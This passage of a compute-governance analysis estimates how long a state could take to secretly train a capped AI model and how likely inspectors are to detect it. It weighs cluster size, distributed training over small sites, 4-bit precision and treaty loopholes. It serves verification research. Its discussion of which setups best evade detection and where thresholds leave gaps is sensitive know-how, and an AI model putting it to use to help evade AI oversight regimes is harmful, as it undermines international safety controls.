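Chip wear therefore matters little for a run that takes weeks. It adds days or weeks to a nine-month run and may rule out a run of many years.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The estimates so far cover pre-training, which developers now often follow with a large amount of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing software, and a checker scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

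During reinforcement learning, most of the chips generate attempts. In Beam's case, those chips made up about 80% of the job's resources. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read the active weights from memory for each token. They therefore spend much of their time moving data and perform relatively few operations, so a FLOP count understates how long reinforcement learning takes.

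Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, or roughly 294,000 chip-days. Pre-training had taken about 135,000 chip-days. If the company had been limited to the 6,144 chips it used for pre-training, reinforcement learning would have taken 48 days. The two stages together would have taken about 70 days, compared with 22 days for pre-training alone.

Other developers use far less chip time for post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training took 4,000 of about 250,000 chip-hours, at a utilisation well below 10%. Post-training can therefore take anywhere from under 2% to more than 200% of the chip time of pre-training.

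A state could also skip pre-training by starting from a model whose weights anyone can download. Using the full 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for post-training takes about three days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and 12 days at 10%.

### The range of plausible times

Once a state's chip stock is known, N and P are fairly certain, and most of the uncertainty lies in C and u. Other states can take C from the agreement when they are estimating how soon a run will cross the cap, but they have to guess it when they are estimating how soon a run will produce a model with a particular ability.

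Estimates of training compute, C, are rough even for models that already exist. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI infers its training compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. Estimates based on chip time depend on a guess about utilisation, u. *It's All Training* (2026) assumes 20% utilisation to convert about 6,100 H100-hours, spent on generating training text, into 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 40% would double that estimate.

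A reasonable low figure for overall utilisation is 13%, which is what Beam achieved. A high figure of 50% would require MegaScale's efficiency and very few interruptions. The table shows how these ranges change the length of the 29-day run on 1,000 H100s.

| Overall utilisation | C is 2.2 times lower | C is 10^24 FLOP | C is 2.2 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 days | 23 days | 51 days |
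| 40% | 13 days | 29 days | 64 days |
| 13% | 40 days | 89 days | 196 days |

The longest time is almost 19 times the shortest. With the same spread, a 289-day run could take from three and a half months to more than five years, before allowing for wear or reinforcement learning. The spread would be wider still for a dangerous model that nobody has yet built, because the proposed caps alone differ by a factor of a thousand.

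States that want to stop a run before it finishes have to plan for the shortest run in the range. If they need ten days to respond, an 11-day run leaves them one day to discover it.

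## Small clusters for longer or large clusters for less time

A state can choose how many of its hidden chips to use for a training run. A small cluster draws less power, fits in a smaller building and needs fewer staff, so other states are less likely to discover it on any given day. But the run takes longer, which gives them more days to find it. In the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) writes that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are more effective against longer operations, which is a reason to train quickly, but that a faster operation has more sites, costs more and is more visible. Rahman expects that some violators, including those training the most capable models, would accept long runs.

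### A model of exposure

Suppose other states discover a run on N chips at a constant rate h(N), so the mean time to discovery is 1/h(N). To stop the run they must discover it within the detection window, T − R. The chance of timely detection is then

1 − exp(−h(N) × (T − R)),

and it is zero if T is shorter than R. The rate multiplied by the time is the exposure.

The simplest assumption is that h grows in proportion to N. A cluster with twice as many chips then attracts attention twice as fast but finishes in half the time, so total exposure is the same at every size. If h = kN and the run needs W chip-days, then T = W/N and total exposure is hT = kW, which does not depend on N.

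Cluster size matters because responding takes time. Discovery in the last R days of training comes too late to stop it, and a large cluster does a bigger share of its training in those days. The exposure to detection early enough to stop the training is kW − kNR, which shrinks as N grows and reaches zero when N = W/R, because the whole run then takes R days.

The table applies this to a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation, which needs about 2.9 million chip-days. It assumes a response time of 60 days and a mean discovery time of one year at 10,000 chips. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast states discover hidden training.

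| Chips | Training time | Mean time to discovery | Discovery at any point in the run | Timely detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 days | 2 years | 55% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 1 year | 55% | 47% |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 6 months | 55% | 37% |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 73 days | 55% | 0% |

Above about 48,000 chips, the run ends within 60 days, so a 60-day response is too late even if the cluster is discovered on the first day. If states could respond in ten days, the chance of timely detection would rise from zero to 48% at 50,000 chips, but only from 51% to 54% at 5,000 chips. A faster response therefore helps mainly against large clusters, and catching small ones requires better search. For a 90% chance of timely detection at 10,000 chips with a 60-day response, the mean discovery time would have to fall from a year to about 100 days.

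The formula assumes that an undiscovered project has the same chance of being found each day, which probably overstates the chance of detecting long runs. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, with a mean discovery time of about seven months, and half are well hidden, with a mean of five years. The average rate is still about one discovery a year, but the chance of timely detection at 10,000 chips falls from 47% to 40%. A project that has already stayed secret for a year is probably one of the well-hidden ones, so another year of searching is less likely to expose it.

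### If discovery grows faster or slower than size

The next table keeps the same inputs but changes how the discovery rate grows with the number of chips.

| Chips | h grows as the square root of N | h grows in proportion to N | h grows as N squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 63% | 51% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 20,000 | 28% | 37% | 60% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If h grows more slowly than N, small clusters are the easiest to catch in time, and a violator does best to use every chip it has. If h grows faster than N, timely detection is most likely at some middle size, because slow runs are hard to notice and very fast ones end before other states can respond. In the last column, the probability of timely detection peaks at about 62% with 24,000 chips, when the run lasts 120 days, twice the response time.

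For a single site, h probably grows faster than N. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people, leave fewer traces and could be mistaken for a larger number of ordinary buildings. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many American sites use enough electricity to mask a cluster of a given size. About 235,000 could mask 16 chips, but fewer than 1,000 could mask 2,048. The larger cluster has 128 times as many chips, but an inspector choosing among the candidate sites at random is more than 235 times as likely to find it. Large sites also have features that small ones don't, such as cooling equipment visible to satellites.

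### The longest run worth starting

A state can't keep reducing its visibility by using ever fewer chips, because better technology eventually makes a slow run pointless. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) first calculated the longest worthwhile run as 1/g years, where g is the combined yearly rate of progress. The limit is 3.6 years if only chips improve, 1.2 years if algorithms also improve, and 6.5 months if budgets grow too. In May 2026 they added a limit of 10.2 months for a developer that keeps buying new chips during the run. Epoch AI later lowered the 1.2-year figure to 8.6 months, mainly because it assumed faster progress in algorithms.

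These calculations describe a company trying to get the most from its money by a deadline. A state with a secret project may only want one model of a certain ability, but similar reasoning applies. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute required threefold a year, and the state's hidden chips would need three years to train the model with today's methods. If the state waits 13 months, the run will take only 11 months and finish a year earlier than if it had started at once. Waiting brings the finish forward whenever the run would take longer than 1/g, provided that the state can obtain the better algorithms. The chips can therefore sit idle for a long time before a run begins, and other states will have months instead of years to detect the run itself.

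According to a reply to *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a limit of about a year on training runs should still roughly hold while progress continues at its recent speed. The reply adds that, in practice, developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A secret project has no release to delay, so it might train for longer than a company would.

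An agreement that slows AI research would also lengthen the longest sensible run. Rahman calculates a limit of 4.5 months at today's rates of progress in chips, algorithms and spending. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in investment. The limit is then

1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) = 2.03 years,

or about 740 days. Other states would have longer to discover a run, but a violator could also manage with fewer chips. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 11,000 H100s to finish within 8.6 months and only 3,900 to finish within 740 days. If h grows in proportion to N, the two runs have the same total exposure. If h grows faster, the smaller cluster is safer for the violator, so slower progress makes detection somewhat harder in this respect.

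### The shortest possible run

Adding chips also stops shortening a training run at some point. Each update to the weights uses one batch of text and starts from the result of the previous update, so more chips can share the work on one batch but can't start the next one early. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates, because its developers used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. If each update took one second, the run would last at least 2.7 days on any number of chips. Developers can make fewer updates by using larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text barely improves each update and wastes compute.

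The chips must also exchange more data per second as their number grows. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, developers can't efficiently use more than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a training run of up to three months, because moving data takes up most of the time in larger runs. A run of that size would occupy more than six million H100s at 40% utilisation, far more than the million or so chips unaccounted for worldwide.

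So neither limit guarantees other states enough time to respond. For most forbidden runs, the size of the hidden stock sets the pace.

### Training across many sites

A state could also divide its chips among several sites, but slow connections between them would delay ordinary training after every batch. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site keeps its own copy of the model and makes many updates independently. The sites then combine their changes and continue. Epoch AI reports that sites can make up to 500 updates between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts the traffic between them 500-fold.

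*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own clusters from communities that train a model together over the internet. Training across a company's own clusters is well advanced. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained Gemini 1 and 1.5 across multiple data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

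At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. The largest active network delivered 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second, about as much as 2,250 H100s at 40% utilisation. But the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that these networks will gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

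The gap to the frontier matters less if the compute cap is low. The largest published DiLoCo run that Rahman lists is Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly half the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. At 20-fold growth a year, the next doubling would take less than three months. Covenant-72B matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so the slow connections caused little delay.

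Spreading a run over more sites makes each operation less useful, because the separate copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that moving from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so the run needs about 1.5 times as much for the same result. By simple extrapolation, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much. Nobody has tested this at scale, and the experiments behind Rahman's estimates used at most 16 copies of the model, while the estimates extend to up to 250 times as many.

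This inefficiency helps other states because the violator needs more chip-days. If a split run takes 1.5 times the compute and each chip-day carries the same risk, the chance of discovery during the 10^26 FLOP run rises from 55% to 70%. Splitting a run makes discovery less likely only if it reduces the risk per chip-day by more than it increases the number of chip-days. It may well do so. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the division of compute among smaller sites as a limitation of methods that states can use without the suspect's permission, such as satellite imagery and energy monitoring.

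### How a network of small sites would come to light

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already forbids owners to link unmonitored clusters, each of up to 16 H100-equivalents, for joint training. But the owner of one cluster could deny that it belonged to a network. MIRI's April 2026 summary, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, treats this as a loophole and amends the draft so that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site in a DiLoCo network normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, so this threshold limits the size of the model that an unregistered site can help train.

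MIRI estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and forces a violator to use five times as many sites. In the full paper a month later, Rahman estimates the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

MIRI expects such a network to be discovered in three main ways. When the agreement begins, its parties would locate and track a very large share of existing AI chips, leaving few for anyone to hide. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any of them might report the project in return for a reward and protection. The United States and China could also carry out challenge inspections of sites they suspect or choose at random, and evidence at one site might reveal the rest. MIRI concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep the network secret.

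That conclusion is most convincing for very large runs. MIRI's argument about technicians refers to tens of thousands of sites, but Rahman estimates that a run of about two years would need several thousand sites for 10^26 FLOP and only two for 10^24. A violator would need hardly any staff for two sites. Even for about 130 sites, Parshall estimates that one or two full-time technicians could keep the chips running, though electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

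Rahman also rates the main countermeasures separately against private groups and against states.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium |
| Limit on unregistered memory | medium | medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low |

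Rahman rates none of these measures as highly effective against a state. Whistleblower programmes do worst of the three methods on MIRI's list, because a programme run by one country can't easily reach people working on another government's secret project. Most existing chips can't report their location, so a registry would have to rely on other records for them.

Parshall, of the Canary Institute, calculates how many random inspections would be enough. Suppose a run uses S sites hidden among H possible buildings, and a visit to the right building succeeds with probability q. For a chance g of finding at least one site, inspectors need about

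H × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / q

visits. This assumes that electricity data have already ruled out every other building. The table gives the yearly number of visits in the United States for a 95% chance within two years, if each site has 16 chips.

| Run | Sites | Visits a year if all succeed | Visits a year if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 5,300 |
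| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only two sites, and the same formula gives about 91,000 visits a year even if every visit succeeds. Parshall assumes 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, the larger runs would need about twice as many sites, so inspectors would need to make about half as many visits.

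The 95% is the chance of finding a site at any time before the run ends. If states need 60 days to respond, the chance of finding the 131-site network early enough is still about 94%, because the run lasts two years. Now suppose the violator uses ten times as many sites and, ignoring any loss of efficiency, finishes in 73 days. Inspectors making the same number of visits per day would still have a 95% chance of finding a site before the run ends. But they would have to find one in the first 13 days to leave states 60 days to respond, and the chance of that is about 41%.

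Parshall also assumes that the government is searching its own territory and trusts its own electricity data. Foreign inspectors would probably get far less access. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, random visits would have about a 2% chance of finding one of the 131 sites in two years. Inspectors would do better by following up intelligence about particular sites, so their success would depend mainly on how good that intelligence is.

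Finding one site doesn't necessarily stop the run, because newer versions of DiLoCo can continue training after losing some sites. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate visits across the whole suspected network. If inspectors wait until they have located more sites, R increases, and they must find the first site correspondingly earlier.

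## Faster chips and lower-precision arithmetic

The estimates so far mostly assume H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. A state could finish sooner with the same number of chips by using newer ones, which perform more operations per second, or by storing numbers in fewer bits, which makes each chip faster. Newer chips help only if the state can still get them, while lower precision works on chips it already has but can damage the model.

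### Peak speeds from the H100 to Rubin

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a rough rule that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. The table shows peak speeds in 10^15 FLOP per second. The figures for Nvidia's and AMD's chips come from the companies themselves, those for Huawei's from Tom's Hardware, and the one for Google's latest training chip from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026).

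| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 20.1 | 40.3 |
| Google TPU 8t | no figure | no figure | 12.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | no figure | 1 | 2 |

Chip specification sheets often list higher speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. According to Nvidia's H100 datasheet, the chip's headline speeds halve without sparse arithmetic. The table uses the lower, "dense" figures for Nvidia's chips.

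Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, Nvidia's 16-bit speed rose fourfold, or about 42% a year, and its 8-bit speed rose almost ninefold, or 72% a year. Longer records show a similar gap. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found growth of 36% a year at 16 bits, while Epoch AI now estimates that machine learning performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. Part of the difference comes from chips that handle shorter numbers.

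Performance per watt has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 40% a year, which would double it in two years, but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29% a year. In its example, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which is growth of 32% a year. A range of 30–40% therefore seems fair.

Developers often get much less from a new chip than its peak speed suggests. The GB300's 16-bit peak is more than twice the H100's, but on Beam each GB300 performed slightly fewer useful operations per second than each H100 in Meta's very large test. Beam's mixture-of-experts design explains some of the shortfall. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical review, puts Rubin's likely advantage over the GB300 at 1.5 to 2 times for most existing software. It also cites Nvidia's claim of a 3.5-fold gain for training optimised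 for 4 bits, which equals the ratio of Rubin's 4-bit peak to the GB200's.

### Why low precision can spoil training

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. In the usual 4-bit format these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The numbers in a model cover a much wider range, so the program divides them into blocks and stores a scale factor for each block.

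Suppose the largest number in a block is 12. The scale factor is then 2, and the smallest positive number the block can hold is 1, so a value of 0.4 becomes zero. One unusually large number can therefore cause small numbers in the same block to be rounded to zero. If such errors build up over many thousands of updates, training may diverge, meaning the model stops improving or gets worse.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how the company's engineers dealt with this. The NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 numbers instead of the 32 in an earlier format, so each outlier affects fewer others, and its scale factors are more exact. The engineers kept the main copy of the weights in 32 bits so that very small corrections could add up. Linear layers do most of the multiplication, and the engineers left 16% of them in 16 bits. Training diverged when they converted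 all the linear layers to 4 bits.

Other parts of the method reduce the harm from rounding:

- Before calculating the corrections to the weights, the program mixes the numbers in each block so that an outlier spreads across the block.
- It scales the weights in square blocks, so the model uses the same rounded weights when it makes a prediction and when the program works backwards from the error.
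- It rounds the corrections partly at random. For example, 2.3 becomes 2 seven times in ten and 3 three times in ten, which gives the right answer on average.

Removing any of these made the results worse on a model with 12 billion weights. The engineers note that smaller models trained on less text may not need all of them, so a state can't rely on a small trial to show that its method will work in a long training run.

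### Results in 8 and 4 bits

Training in 8 bits is now common. Nvidia's engineers trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in 8 bits, using a method taken partly from the developers of DeepSeek-V3, and again in 4 bits. The 4-bit run was the longest of its kind publicly documented at the time.

The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better in mathematics, but in programming it scored 56.7%, compared with 59.5% for the 8-bit model. The engineers suspect that the programming gap is noise. They could narrow the gap in loss by switching to 16 bits near the end of the run, when the program makes smaller and smaller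 changes to the weights.

By the usual formula, the run took 6 × 12 billion × 10 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is almost three-quarters of the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, so a state planning a run near that cap could follow a published 4-bit method. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 140 times larger. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several 4-bit methods on medium-sized models but leaves open whether the findings hold for larger production runs or for post-training.

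Nvidia's study examined accuracy and didn't set out to measure running time, but its method allows a rough estimate of the speed-up. A GB300's peak is six times higher at 4 bits than at 16. If 84% of the work runs six times faster and the other 16% runs at the old speed, the run takes

0.84 / 6 + 0.16 = 0.30

of its original time, a 3.3-fold gain. Doing the last fifth of the training entirely in 16 bits reduces the gain to about 2.3-fold. Using 8 bits throughout would give at most a twofold gain, so the extra benefit of 4 bits may be modest. The true gains are probably smaller still, because the engineers also kept other parts of the model in higher precision and because chips spend time waiting for data.

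### Frozen and replenished stocks

Koopmanschap and Barten list hardware progress among the trends that make a compute cap harder to maintain, because the same amount of compute fits in a smaller facility. How much this progress helps a cheater depends on whether they can still get new chips.

A state that hides 10,000 H100s before an agreement begins and never adds to them wouldn't benefit from faster chips elsewhere. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could at best shorten a run of 10^26 FLOP from 289 days to 145. The state couldn't repeat that gain by switching to 4 bits, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode. A state with GB300s could gain more, but Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, with little or no room left below 4 bits.

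After that, a state with a fixed stock of chips can improve only its software. Raising utilisation from 40% to the 55% that ByteDance achieved would shorten a training run by about a quarter. Better algorithms could cut the FLOP needed for the run by much more. The stock also slowly shrinks as chips fail.

New chips make a larger difference. If the same state secretly acquired 1,000 Rubins, enough to fill 14 of Nvidia's racks, its total 8-bit speed would rise by 88%. The run would take 77 days instead of 145, provided the old and new chips worked together efficiently. If the state could replace all its chips every year with the same number of the latest ones, its training times would fall by a factor of about 1.6 a year on Epoch AI's trend.

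But every delivery gives other states another chance to discover the project, especially if inspectors track new chips from the factory. Export controls have been much easier to evade. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Faster chips reduce the number a violator needs, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that fewer chips are easier to divert, for example during transport.

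A state that makes its own chips may get less performance from each one. The Ascend 950, which Epoch AI describes as Huawei's flagship for 2026, has half the peak 8-bit performance of an H100 and about one-seventeenth that of a Rubin. Replacing a hidden cluster's H100s one for one with Ascends would slow it down, though adding Ascends to the cluster would speed it up.

Hardware progress before an agreement helps both kinds of cheat, because it improves the chips available to hide. If chips become 1.6 times as fast each year, a stock hidden two years later would be about 2.6 times as fast for the same number of chips. The stock could also be larger, since the AI computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

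### Smaller sites for the same run

Better performance per watt lets a state fit a training run into a smaller building with a smaller power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip. Nvidia says that a 100 MW data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kilowatts each. The table uses these figures for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

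| Chip and precision | Chips needed to finish in 289 days | Power for those chips | Training time at a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days |
| H100, 8-bit | 5,000 | 5 MW | 145 days |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 2,500 | 6 MW | 181 days |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 570 | 1.4 MW | 41 days |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 290 | 0.7 MW | 21 days |

At 16-bit precision, Rubins cut the site's power by only about 40%. Most of the reduction in the table comes from the lower precisions that Rubin's designers favoured. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout, which is optimistic for 8-bit training and especially for 4-bit, since some of the work has to stay in higher precision.

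The power estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI chips account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would need about 17.5 MW on that basis, making the older site even larger by comparison. But Nvidia's figure for Rubin is for a very large site built to Nvidia's own design, and a small hidden site would probably need more power per chip.

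Even so, newer chips weaken detection by satellite, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable only above about 10 MW. At a site just under that limit, a run on H100s at 16 bits would take 289 days, so other states with a 60-day response would have 229 days to discover it. On Rubins at 8 bits, the run could end in 41 days, before a 60-day response could take effect. A state willing to take 289 days with Rubins could use a 1.4 MW site. A site of roughly that size can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, without the cooling towers typical of a 10 MW site.

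### Precision in the wording of a cap

Training a given model on a given text takes about the same number of operations at any precision. A cap on total FLOP should therefore count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If it counted the 4-bit operation as only a quarter as much, a developer working in 4 bits could train the same model on four times as much text under the same cap. Inspectors who estimate FLOP from chip use also need to know the precision. Training on 1,000 H100s for 29 days comes to about 10^24 FLOP at 16 bits but could reach 2 × 10^24 at 8 bits.

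The choice of precision matters even more for limits on computing speed. The limit of 10^19 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* would allow 2,500 Rubin chips if they are measured by peak 16-bit speed, about 570 by peak 8-bit speed, or about 285 by peak 4-bit speed.

Scher and colleagues count H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed, so each Rubin counts as about four, and three Rubins would fall below their limit of 16 for an unmonitored cluster. At 40% utilisation, three Rubins would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 18 months at 8 bits or nine months at 4 bits, compared with nearly five years for 16 H100s at 16 bits. A forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster may therefore now be fast enough to be worth attempting. Three Rubins have only 864 gigabytes of memory, so they would also fall below MIRI's proposed limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

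A limit on the number of chips that didn't adjust for their speed would be even looser, because 16 Rubins have the 16-bit speed of 65 H100s and the 8-bit speed of 141 H100s.

Drafters could instead use Total Processing Performance, which Epoch AI uses to compare chips. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits used for each value. By this measure, a Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s, so only one would fit under the limit of 16. But the measure gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one, which understates Rubin's usefulness if 4-bit training works nearly as well, as it did in Nvidia's test. A stricter rule would rate each chip by its peak speed at the lowest precision that developers have shown to work for training. One Rubin would then count as nearly 18 H100s, so even one would have to be in a monitored facility.

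## Better algorithms and falling compute requirements

A state that can't get more chips can still train faster by finding a way to produce the same model with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency rises as the FLOP needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls. If a model took 10^26 FLOP in one year and developers can match it with 5 × 10^25 the next, efficiency has doubled, and the run takes half as long on the same chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, because part of the gain comes from better training text.

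Better algorithms shorten the run needed for a given ability, but they don't change how long a given number of operations takes. Suppose the compute needed halves every eight months. A run that would take T₀ days if it started today then takes

T = T₀ / 2^(m/8)

days if it starts m months from now. On 10,000 H100s, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP and 289 days today would need 145 days after eight months and 72 after sixteen. If other states need 60 days to respond, their detection window falls from 229 days to 85 and then to 12.

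### The historical estimate

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023, which researchers had scored on how well they predicted standard collections of text. Few of these models had exactly the same score, so the team couldn't simply compare equals. Instead, it fitted one formula to all of them. The starting point was a known relationship for a model's loss, or prediction error:

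L = L₀ + a/n^α + b/d^β,

where n is the number of weights, d is the number of training tokens and the other symbols on the right are constants. The error falls as the model and its training text grow. Ho and colleagues let it fall with the calendar year too, as if a newer model had more weights and more text than it really did. Training compute is roughly 6 × n × d, so the yearly gains in n and d together show how fast the compute requirement falls.

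The team tested about 90 versions of the formula. In its preferred version, the compute needed halves every 6.1 months, while a pool of versions gave 7.5 months. The paper first reported a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, but as published it gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The compute needed falls 2.8-fold each year, with the published interval equivalent to a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

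Ho and colleagues are cautious about extending the trend. It implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Their formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

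### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer estimates show a faster trend. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average with the levels weighted by judgment. For the following year, MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

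Each line is based on only a few models, so one unusual pair can distort it. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold a year (5^12).

"Catch-up" progress means matching an ability that some developer has already reached. This can take unusually little compute because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using about 3% of its training compute. Distillation doesn't help a developer go beyond the best existing model, so the compute needed probably falls faster for a violator copying a known model than for one attempting something new.

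Two other papers give lower figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, finds 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for pre-training and post-training together is tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. The table shows how much each rate would shorten a 289-day run if it started a year later.

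| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | 289-day run, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 102 days |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 83 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 48 days |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 29 days |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.9 months | 18 days |
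| MIRI, weighted | 60-fold | 2 months | 5 days |

Some of the lower estimates are similar, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months. One is by Ho and colleagues, and another is a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about threefold a year, but it is for the cost of running models, not training them.

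### Gains that appear only at large scale

While algorithms improved, developers also made their largest training runs several times bigger each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that this growth produced much of the measured gain in efficiency. One at a time, they changed the components of a small transformer, the design behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from an older design, the LSTM, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate effects would predict 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total at small scale was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

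The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a modest accuracy, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer. For a higher accuracy it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale even though nobody had improved its design in between. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and divided the total gain into three parts:

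- The switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain.
- A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text gave 3.7-fold, and this gain also depends on scale.
- The remaining improvements gave 2.6-fold.

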